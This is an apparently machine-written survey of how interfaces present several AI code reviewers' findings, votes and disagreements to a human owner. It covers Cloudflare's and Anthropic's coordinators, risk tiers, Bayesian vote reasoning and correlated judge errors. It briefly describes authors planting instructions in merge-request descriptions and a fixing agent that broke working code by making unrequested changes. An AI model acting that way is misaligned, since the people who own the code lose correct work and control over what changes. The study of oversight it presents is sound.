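# Interfaces for showing a human owner the disagreements, open risks and evidence from several AI reviewers

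## Who are the AI reviewers, and what does their owner have to decide?

In AI review, automated reviewers, often several at once, check a piece of work before a person decides whether to accept it. The work may be a computer program, a document, or a task done by an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own). A review interface, such as a web page, a comment thread or a short report, shows that person what the reviewers found. Most of the evidence about such interfaces comes from software, where programmers were checking each other's work long before AI. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, which bundles the altered lines with a description and a discussion thread. Someone then merges it into the main code or sends it back.

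The *owner* is the person who decides whether to accept the work and answers for the result, even if they wrote none of it. GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for the code they commit even if an AI wrote it. The team behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar rule, "You land it, you own it" (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Here, a *reviewer* is any AI agent, AI judge or automated check that examines the work and reports on it.

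Reviewers produce findings and verdicts. A *finding* is one specific problem, such as a line that mishandles an empty password. A *verdict* is an overall judgement, such as accept, reject or uncertain. Some products supply only findings. For example, Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that posts comments on individual lines but neither approves nor blocks the pull request.

The *raw artifact* behind both is the work itself and its full records: the code change, the test log, and the transcript of everything an agent did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of why a summary cannot replace it. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

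An owner can err by following AI advice when it is wrong (*overreliance*) or rejecting it when it is right (*underreliance*). People also rely too much on simpler tools, such as software tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising coding agents. One shortcut they recorded was treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

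### More changes than anyone can read

Code review used to keep pace with code writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls this a happy accident, and AI agents have ended it. According to Wang, the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 500 hours of work a day.

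He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured how such growth affects human review. They studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. That figure excludes pull requests from bot accounts but includes both human-written and AI-written ones, though by the end the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

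The human review that remained also included less written feedback. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at roughly half. The company did not undo merged changes more often than before, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects nobody traced, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain.

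The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. The true figure is probably lower, since a maintainer can look at a change without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of repositories merging every agent-written pull request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. People still review changes, but a smaller share of them. The two findings are compatible because a repository leaves the unreviewed group as soon as one of its agents' pull requests gets a review.

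Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Yet developers who used AI to review did not report less trouble keeping up with the volume. One plausible reason is that they also have to read the AI reviewer's output. Anthropic's teaching material, *AI in the PR review loop*, leaves the person to decide whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

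### What each kind of reviewer can establish

**Agents that investigate.** An investigating agent receives the change and the rest of the code. It can open other files, search, run commands and write tests, and it reports its findings. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how many real bugs such agents catch in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects, then asked agents to review the pull requests that had introduced them, without mentioning that there was a bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, included the known bug in its top five findings in 71.9% of cases.

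Human reviewers score 50% in the same study by design, because half the bugs were ones they had caught before merging and half were ones that surfaced later. The agent's results on each half are more informative. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through and missed about a fifth of those they had caught.

The agents did worse on large changes, on bugs that a reader could not see in the altered lines, and on private company code, where more of the bugs were of that kind. They mostly read code, and even the best model ran it in fewer than one turn in ten. Results were worse on another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where the strongest agent found only about a third of the known defects.

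Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude models on harder cases, 90 agent-written patches (small code fixes) that had all passed a benchmark's official tests. Stronger tests and a manual recheck showed that 55 were wrong. At every effort setting, every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, and the smallest model on low effort accepted 78%. The models rejected correct patches much less often, in 27 of 315 reviews.

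So the owner can check a specific finding from an agent, but an agent's failure to find anything is only weak evidence that there are no defects. Findings are also not always as dependable as those from these reviewers, which were told to reject only for defects that mattered. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), which mined developers' responses to the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit, counts 35.8% of the reported issues as false positives.

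An **AI judge** is a language model that checks work against written criteria, usually called a rubric, and gives a yes-or-no answer or a score. Judges are now about as accurate as one careful person. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 cases labelled by people. On transcripts of coding agents, the best model reached 89.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on cases that meet the criterion and on cases that don't. The human annotators scored 90.5% against the final labels.

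In one of their examples, an agent has secret instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses and cites the rule. The judge is supposed to check whether the agent kept its instructions secret, but it wrongly passes the agent for refusing to reveal the key.

Newer judges make errors at a similar rate. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, used GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge, which matched the human consensus 89.9% of the time. People upheld 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. This judge's fails therefore need a second look more than its passes do. Shen and colleagues saw the reverse with code reviewers, so an owner can't assume that different reviewers make the same kinds of mistakes. A judge also doesn't assess anything its rubric leaves out.

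**Deterministic checks**, such as tests and static analysis, follow fixed rules. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A static analyser inspects the code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns. A well-built check gives the same result every time, which makes it easy to overestimate what a pass shows.

A passing test shows that the program behaved as expected on the inputs tested. The widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified pairs real bug reports with tests. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor wrote extra tests for patches that had passed all the official ones, and 26.8% of those patches behaved differently from the accepted fix. Tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests so specific that a reasonable correct fix would fail them. Shen and colleagues reclassified seven "wrong" patches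 as correct because the tests they failed had checked incidental details, such as the wording of a message.

Static analysers miss many real vulnerabilities, and some of their warnings are false alarms. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) cites studies in which analysers for C missed 47–80% of 192 real vulnerabilities, and in which seven Java tools together missed 70.9%. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, concludes that they mainly detect low-level coding flaws and provide little coverage of insecure design. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) counts 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs in a set of hand-checked warnings from Tencent.

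### Why reviewers differ

Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether the program crashes on an empty file. Yang and colleagues saw agents rely on a misleading description or code comment when reading the code would have revealed the error. An agent that does this will contradict one that checks the code. Running the program usually settles the disagreement.

Running the program does not help when reviewers disagree about criteria, meaning what the work was supposed to do. One task in ShellBench asks an assistant to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that decided the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but 331 failed solely because they left out required sources, and they received the same grade as an attempt that recommended a closed venue. Whether those 331 are failures depends on how much the user cares about the sources. For 32 of Shen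 and colleagues' 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may also never have required the behaviour that the failing test checks. Someone with authority over the requirement has to decide such cases.

Clear criteria reduce disagreement between AI reviewers but don't eliminate it. In *SecRespond* (2026), three judges from different developers applied the same rubric to security agents' work, and each pair gave identical scores on only 72–75% of the items.

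Reviewers may also agree that a problem exists but rate its severity differently. Anthropic's service marks each finding as important, minor or already present before the change. Each team can redefine "important", so the same bug may be important in one project and minor in another. When Yang and colleagues compared their own severity ratings with a model's, agreement was 0.64 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.90 when they merged the levels into two, high and low, so most of the disagreement was over finer distinctions within those two groups.

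Finally, reviewers can seem to disagree because they examined different things. In Anthropic's service, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a team can tell all of them to skip certain files. A run that crashes or times out posts no findings and does not block the merge. The absence of a comment is therefore evidence about the work only if the reviewer looked and found nothing. The reviewer may instead have been told to skip the file, or its run may not have finished.

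### An invented example: the refund change

In an invented example, an AI agent has changed the code that pays refunds for an online shop, and one owner has ten minutes to decide whether to merge the change. The tests pass, and neither the static analyser nor an agent that checks correctness finds a problem. An agent that checks security warns that the code can issue the same refund twice. Two of three AI judges conclude that the change meets its specification, and the third concludes that it does not.

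Counted as votes, the results are five in favour and two against, but that count is almost worthless. Static analysers seldom check for design flaws like paying a refund twice, so this one would probably have reported nothing whether or not the flaw was there. The tests would pass with the flaw present unless one of them requests the same refund twice, and the owner can't tell from the list of results whether any does. The correctness agent may never have considered repeated requests, or it may have tried them and found them safe. If it found them safe, it disagrees with the security agent about a fact, and one new test could show which is right.

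The judges may also disagree because the specification is vague and they read it differently, in which case more testing will not reconcile them. If the double refund is real, somebody still has to decide how much it matters. A rare error that the accounts department can reverse is a different risk from one that any customer can trigger at will.

Any decision the owner makes will follow some reviewers and overrule others, so it can involve both overreliance and underreliance. The owner can't read the change, the test log and the agents' transcripts in ten minutes, but may be able to answer one question if the interface makes clear which one.

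## How do working systems combine many reviews into one report?

In the refund example, the owner receives seven separate results. Working systems rarely present results separately. Most use a *coordinator*, an AI model or program that merges several reviewers' outputs into one report. The coordinator removes duplicates, sorts the remaining findings and drops any it classifies as wrong or trivial. Cloudflare and Anthropic have both described their systems in enough detail for an outsider to trace a finding from the reviewer that raised it to the owner's screen, or to the point where it is dropped.

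### Cloudflare's coordinator

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a system to review its engineers' merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). In an early attempt, Cloudflare gave one model the code change and asked it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), this produced vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The current system divides the review among up to seven specialist AI reviewers, and a separate, stronger model combines their findings.

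Before any specialist starts, a program decides how much review the change needs. It strips out files that engineers seldom write by hand, such as lists of exact library versions, but keeps database migrations, which alter how the company stores its data. It then assigns a risk tier. A change of up to 10 lines gets one general reviewer, a change of up to 100 lines gets a few specialists, and anything larger gets all of them. All the specialists also review any change that touches more than 20 files or any file whose path suggests security, such as one in a folder for login code.

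These rules are cheap and predictable, but they depend on size and file names. A two-line change to the refund code could count as trivial if its file path didn't sound sensitive, and the security specialist would then never see it. About 60% of runs in the first month were in the top tier, which gets the full review. Those runs cost an average of $1.68, compared with 20 cents for a trivial change.

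The specialist reviewers cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instructions that each project keeps for AI agents. Each works in its own session and can open other files or search the code. Its prompt lists what to report and what to leave out. For example, the security reviewer should report a password left in the code, but not "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions". Reviewers return findings in a fixed format and assign each finding one of three severities. *Critical* means the problem will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, *warning* means a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and *suggestion* means an improvement worth considering.

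The coordinator then reads all the findings together. When two specialists report the same problem, it keeps one copy. It moves misfiled findings to the right category, so a performance problem raised by the code-quality reviewer goes under performance. It also drops findings it classes as speculative, petty, false or contrary to the project's conventions, and it can check the source code when a finding is uncertain. Cloudflare reserves its most expensive models for the coordinator, and they account for about 52% of the system's cost.

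The coordinator also reads the merge request's description and comments, where an author could try to plant instructions for it. Cloudflare removes from this text the tags that separate parts of the prompt, so that a description can't be read as another part. Inaccurate descriptions remain a risk, and Yang and colleagues saw them mislead reviewing agents.

What survives the merging determines the decision:

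| Findings left after merging | Decision | Effect in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | Approves the change |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | Approves the change |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approved with comments | Approves the change |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | Withdraws the system's earlier approval |
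| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | Requests changes and blocks the merge |

Cloudflare designed these rules to favour approval, so a single warning on an otherwise clean change does not block it. If the system blocks a change, a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to force an approval regardless of what the AI reviewers found. Cloudflare added this override for urgent fixes and for times when an AI provider is down, and it records each use.

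The engineer first sees one comment, sorted into sections such as security and performance, along with the decision to approve or block the change. The system also attaches notes to particular lines of code, which the engineer has to open the change to see. The comment leaves out duplicates and everything the coordinator's filter rejected.

When a developer pushes a new version, the coordinator receives its own previous comment and the status of each finding. It leaves out findings that the developer has fixed and closes their threads, and it must repeat the ones that remain. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved and raises it again only if the problem gets materially worse, so a risk can leave the list without being fixed. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the reason and either closes the thread or argues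 back.

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 runs on 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. The median run took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average run cost $1.19. The runs produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 each. Engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proudest of this low override rate, but engineers may accept a block without agreeing with it.

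The number of distinct problems is probably well below 159,103, because the average merge request went through 2.7 runs and the coordinator repeats unfixed findings each time. Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer adds up to only 145,207. Of those, about 55% are suggestions, 40% warnings and 5% critical. Cloudflare says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its table the code-quality reviewer's share is 8.6%. It doesn't say how many findings the coordinator dropped.

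### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's product also has several specialised agents examine a change in parallel. It adds a verification step that checks each candidate finding against the code's actual behaviour, then removes duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them. Reviews average 20 minutes and $15–25 each, according to Anthropic's documentation from August 2026, so they take several times as long as Cloudflare's and cost more than ten times as much.

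The owner first sees an overview comment, plus comments on the lines where the agents found problems. A coloured marker on each line comment shows the problem's severity, and a collapsed section beneath it explains why the agent raised the finding and how the system verified it. Most of the text is in that section. Imbue (2026), an AI company, compared full comments of more than 6,000 characters with versions cut to a summary of less than 1,000.

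Imbue tested what happens when another AI agent reads the review and has to fix the code. The reviewer raised issues in eight of the 15 tasks that the first agent had solved, mostly requesting more tests. In one task, the fixing agent made changes beyond those requested and broke working code. Imbue concludes that more detailed comments make such overreach easier. Collapsing the reasoning may therefore work better for a person, who can open it when a finding looks doubtful, than for an agent that receives the whole text at once.

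A second click, on the details of the automated check, opens a table of every finding with its file and line. The table is a useful backup because GitHub sometimes rejects a comment when the line it refers to has moved. The check never blocks a merge, but it provides a machine-readable count of findings at each severity, which a team can use to write its own blocking rule. Cloudflare's coordinator makes a decision that a person can override, whereas Anthropic's product leaves the decision to the owner or a rule the team has chosen.

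The product discards duplicates and any finding that fails verification. By default it also ignores formatting and missing tests, and teams can exclude more through an instruction file. The documentation suggests posting at most five minor findings and giving only a count of the rest, or posting only important findings after the first review. Giving a count is safer because the owner at least learns that there are more findings. An example file in Anthropic's teaching material contains instructions to make three separate passes over the code and label each finding with the pass that produced it, so the owner can see what the reviewer was looking for.

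Developers who run the review themselves can also choose how certain a finding must be to appear in the report. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that the lowest effort setting shows only the most certain findings, while higher settings add less certain ones. A report with no findings at the lowest setting may therefore have left out less certain ones.

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, reports figures from the company's own use. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be much higher because engineers can ignore a finding they think is wrong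 without marking it.

The March announcement described approval as a human decision, but by November Anthropic was offering to automate that too. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes two additions, both still in beta. One agent responds to findings and failed tests by changing the code, then posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. Another approves changes that fit a policy the team has written. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that a change can be merged without human involvement if the policy allows it and the team has turned on automatic merging.

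Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approving agent in observe-only mode. Once the agent can approve changes, the owner of a routine change decides in advance, when they write the policy, and may never see the review.

### How the Claude Code team uses votes and risk tiers

The Anthropic team that develops Claude Code has a stricter process than the standard product's. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and the team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Wang says the checks begin before the pull request exists. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, then a second agent reviews the change without having seen the work that led to it.

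Once the pull request is open, some agents look for bugs and others, called verifiers, vote on each finding. The system posts a finding only if enough verifiers agree with it, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese trade-press summary of the team's account. The system drops findings that concern only style or tidiness. Each posted finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes the problem or closes the thread with a reason. A separate security review can also block the merge.

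A classifier, here a model that reads the change and sorts it by risk, then decides how many people must approve it:

- **Low risk:** nobody, provided the automated checks pass. Examples are documentation, wording, and additions that the team can switch off.
- **Medium risk:** one person. This covers ordinary product changes and some sensitive areas, such as the code that updates the program automatically.
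- **High risk:** two people.

A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when the tier doesn't require it. Some parts of the code always need human approval. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) mentions billing as an area where people stay involved, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Cloudflare's tiers determine how many AI reviewers examine a change, while the Claude Code team's tiers determine how many people do. Because the classifier reads the change, it could detect that a two-line edit affects refunds, which a rule based on line counts cannot.

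Claude has usually reviewed and corrected a change at least once before a person looks at it. The person starts with the revised version and comments ranked by severity. They can open the closed threads to see earlier objections, but a problem that Claude fixed before opening the pull request may never appear there, and findings that lost the vote don't appear either.

The team had trouble with repeat reviews. On one internal change, the reviewer and the agent fixing the code went through more than 50 rounds in one night. The team found that about 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was mostly finding a few more of the old bugs each time. Coding agents make this worse because they respond to every minor comment, and each response starts another round.

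According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. @IT writes that after the team revised its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Fewer rounds save time, but these figures alone can't show whether the reviewer also reports fewer real bugs. To measure that separately, the team runs the reviewer every day on a collection of changes that caused incidents or that it had to undo.

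From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later undid fell by more than 40%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the interface, or even of AI review. Anthropic calls the review "one layer of a broader process" in the announcement quoted by ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. That process also includes tests, a security review, human approval and gradual release.

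The reverted share would also have fallen if most of the extra pull requests were small and safe, even if the reviewer had caught nothing. The total number of reverts may still have grown. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before. The team does not yet have a mechanism that automatically requires more human approval when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval.

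Paddo's main criticism is of the vote. All the voting agents are Claude, so they may share a blind spot, and several agents that make the same mistake could outvote one that is right. His own logs include 51 reviews in which a model from another company checked a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them, the other model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. Two other models independently found one of these bugs, in which the code counted a refund twice after a payment timeout.

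As paddo says, the numbers are rough. One pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. Still, the logs show that other models can find serious bugs in code that one model has passed, even if that model checked it a second time.

### How merging removes dissent

In the refund example, the security agent warns that the code can pay the same refund twice. Cloudflare's coordinator would judge this warning before the owner saw anything, and the same evidence could lead to three different outcomes. If the coordinator rated the problem as critical, the system would block the merge. If it rated the problem as a single warning with no risk to production, the system would approve the change and mention the problem in a comment. If it dismissed a repeated request as too speculative,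 the owner would see an approval and no sign that any reviewer had objected.

A vote can also hide information from the owner. If too few verifiers accept a warning, the owner never sees it. If enough accept it, the owner sees its severity but not whether the vote was close. Merging duplicates hides information too. The owner may want to know that two specialists found the same bug independently, but the merged entry can look just like one from a single reviewer. If the specialists rated the bug differently, the merged entry shows only one severity.

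Reports made up of findings also tend to leave out evidence that something works. The correctness agent may have sent the same refund request twice and seen the program reject the second one. That would be the best available reason to doubt the security agent's warning, but a comment that lists only problems would leave it out. The coordinator might also turn the third judge's objection to the specification into a finding or drop it, and either way the owner would not learn that the other two judges had disagreed.

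The companies accept these losses to reduce noise. Cloudflare says that without firm instructions about what to leave out, its reviewers produced so many speculative warnings that developers would soon learn to ignore them all. At ten findings per run instead of 1.2, the same month would have produced about 1.3 million findings. The builders of other systems have similar aims. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes layers of automated checks for the coding agent OpenHands, designed so that people spend time only on changes worth merging.

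Leaving weak findings out of the main comment reduces noise, but noise doesn't justify deleting them. A system could store the rejected findings with the coordinator's reasons and show the owner only their number. Anthropic's system already works this way for material that passes the filter: it collapses the reasoning and shows a count of the minor findings it didn't post.

Stored findings would also let a team check the filter. The Claude Code team's daily test can show that the reviewer missed a known bug, but either no agent noticed the bug or one did and the verifiers voted it down. Running the test with and without the vote would distinguish these cases and show how many real bugs the vote removes along with the false alarms.

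## What does disagreement between AI reviewers say about who is right?

A vote treats every reviewer's opinion as equal evidence. Whether that is reasonable depends on how accurate each reviewer is, how common defects are, and how often the reviewers make the same mistakes. A few calculations show how much the share of reviewers reporting a defect can differ from the actual chance that it exists.

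### Three reviewers with the same job

Suppose three reviewers look for the same defects. Each catches 80% of defective changes and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, and 5% of all changes are defective. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one reviewer makes the others no more likely to err on the same change. Of 1,000 changes, 50 are then defective and 950 are sound:

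| Reviewers that flag the change | Defective changes | Sound changes | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 486.4 | Under 0.1% |
| One | 4.8 | 364.8 | 1% |
| Two | 19.2 | 91.2 | 17% |
| Three | 25.6 | 7.6 | 77% |

The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule to odds. Before any review, the odds of a defect are 1 to 19. A flag is four times as likely on a defective change as on a sound one (80% against 20%), so each flag multiplies the odds by four, and each pass divides them by four. A flag and a pass cancel out, so two flags and a pass give the same odds as a single flag. One flag and two passes are mildly reassuring, since they lower the chance of a defect from 5% to 1%.

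When two of three reviewers flag a change as defective, they are wrong about five times out of six, because sound changes are much more common than defective ones. Acting only on unanimous flags would remove most of the false alarms but also miss almost half of the defects.

The assumed catch rate is a little above the 71.9% that Yang and colleagues measured for the best agent. An older model from the same developer scored 47.7% a few months earlier, so a team that uses such figures has to measure them again when it changes models.

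### Reviewers with different jobs

In another example, a security specialist replaces one of the three reviewers. It catches 60% of security defects and wrongly flags 2% of changes that have none. The other two reviewers never look for security defects. If 5% of changes contain one, then in every 1,000 changes the specialist flags 30 of the 50 defective ones and 19 of the 950 others. When the specialist is the only reviewer to flag a change, it is right 30 times out of 49, or 61% of the time.

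An interface that showed only "1 of 3 reviewers objected" would look the same in both examples, although the chance of a defect is 1% in the first and 61% in the second. In the second example, the specialist's flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 30, because the specialist has a 60% chance of raising it when the defect is present and a 2% chance when it is absent. The other two reviewers' passes don't change the odds, because those reviewers never looked for the defect.

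In the refund example, this reading applies to the security agent's warning unless another reviewer also checked for repeated refunds. If a reviewer with the 80% and 20% rates from the first example had checked and found no problem, the chance of a defect would fall from 61% to 28%. If two such reviewers had found no problem, it would fall to 9%.

A pass from the specialist is weaker evidence than a flag. The specialist misses 40% of the defects in its class, so a pass only lowers the chance of such a defect from 5% to 2%. The 61% chance that a flag is right depends on how common these defects are. If only 1% of changes had one, the same flag would be right 23% of the time.

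### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Both examples assumed independent errors, but AI reviewers often go wrong on the same cases. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes ten AI reviewers that all agreed a security flaw was real, before a single test showed that it did not exist.

A common measure of this problem is the effective number of reviewers. The formula comes from survey statistics, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of AI judges. If a panel has n reviewers and the average correlation between their errors is r, its effective number is

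n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To measure r, a team needs cases whose correct answers it knows. For each case, it records a 1 for every reviewer that is wrong and a 0 for every reviewer that is right, then averages the correlations between all pairs of reviewers. A panel of n reviewers counts as n independent reviewers if r is 0, but as only one if r is 1, because they are then wrong on exactly the same cases. Five reviewers at r = 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or two in this example.

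The formula compares how much averages vary. The average of five independent votes has a fifth of the variance of one vote, but correlation between the votes makes the variance larger. At a correlation of r = 0.5, the average of five votes varies as much as the average of 1.7 independent ones, so the effective number of votes is 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. An effective number of 1.7 therefore doesn't mean that two reviewers could replace the five.

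Suppose that, in the first example, the three reviewers behave like copies of one reviewer on a random half of the changes and err independently on the other half. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5. When all three flag a change, the chance of a defect falls from 77% to 25%, not much higher than the 17% when only two flag it. The number of defective changes that all three pass rises from 0.4 to 5.2 per 1,000 changes. Other patterns of shared error would give different figures with the same correlation, but correlation generally weakens unanimous results the most.

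### How much models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company shared wrong answers more often than other pairs, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when from different companies.

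In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with similarly accurate models from other developers.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore share a blind spot with the agent that wrote the code, as well as with the other reviewers.

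Three studies from 2026 calculated effective numbers for panels of judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Hossain and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two responses. They tested five small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each with two prompts, and then three leading commercial models. *SynthAVE* used 21 judge configurations to check labels for products in online shops.

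| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Product-label judges (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But ambiguity explains little of the overlap in errors, because even on items where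 at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li tested 32 models on the same kinds of question and found an effective number of about two when each answer was scored as right or wrong. When the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. A team therefore can't carry an effective number over from one task or purpose to another.

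Asking the same model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes from one model. Using five votes instead of one from a small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. The three commercial models had the lowest effective number in the table, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also tried a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges, which had a higher effective number, 3.8, but whose majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its 21 judges. Accuracy and independence both matter, and a panel of excellent judges can be right nearly always even if their unanimous agreement adds little evidence beyond any one judge's verdict.

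A group of judges can also make the same mistakes without the average correlation showing it. In 104 of 319 cases where the majority of Hossain and colleagues' open-weight judges was wrong, removing one cluster of similar judges made the vote correct. This supports paddo's worry that several agents with the same blind spot could outvote one that is right. The count leaves out any correct majorities that removing the cluster would have made wrong, so it doesn't show that a team should routinely remove such clusters.

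### Does a model from another developer help?

Evidence is mixed on whether choosing reviewers from different developers makes their errors less correlated. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different developers were about as correlated as pairs from the same one (0.42 and 0.40). *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. Its configurations varied prompts as well as models, and changing the prompt helped much less than changing the family.

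Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found that two Claude judges agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with judges from other developers. The Claude judges labeled what AI agents said to a teammate, for example as complying or objecting. To test whether the two agreed only because they were alike, the researchers had judges from four other developers label 184 of the same messages. The two Claude judges agreed with each other on 80% of them. One agreed with the other developers' judges on 80–84%, and the other on 76–82%.

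This result contradicts the expectation that models from one developer always make the same judgments. It is weaker evidence about whether they make the same errors, because two judges can also agree when both are right. The test used only 184 messages, so it could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

Even a different kind of model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a decision model called Jev. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, the median answer of three language models was the same wrong answer.

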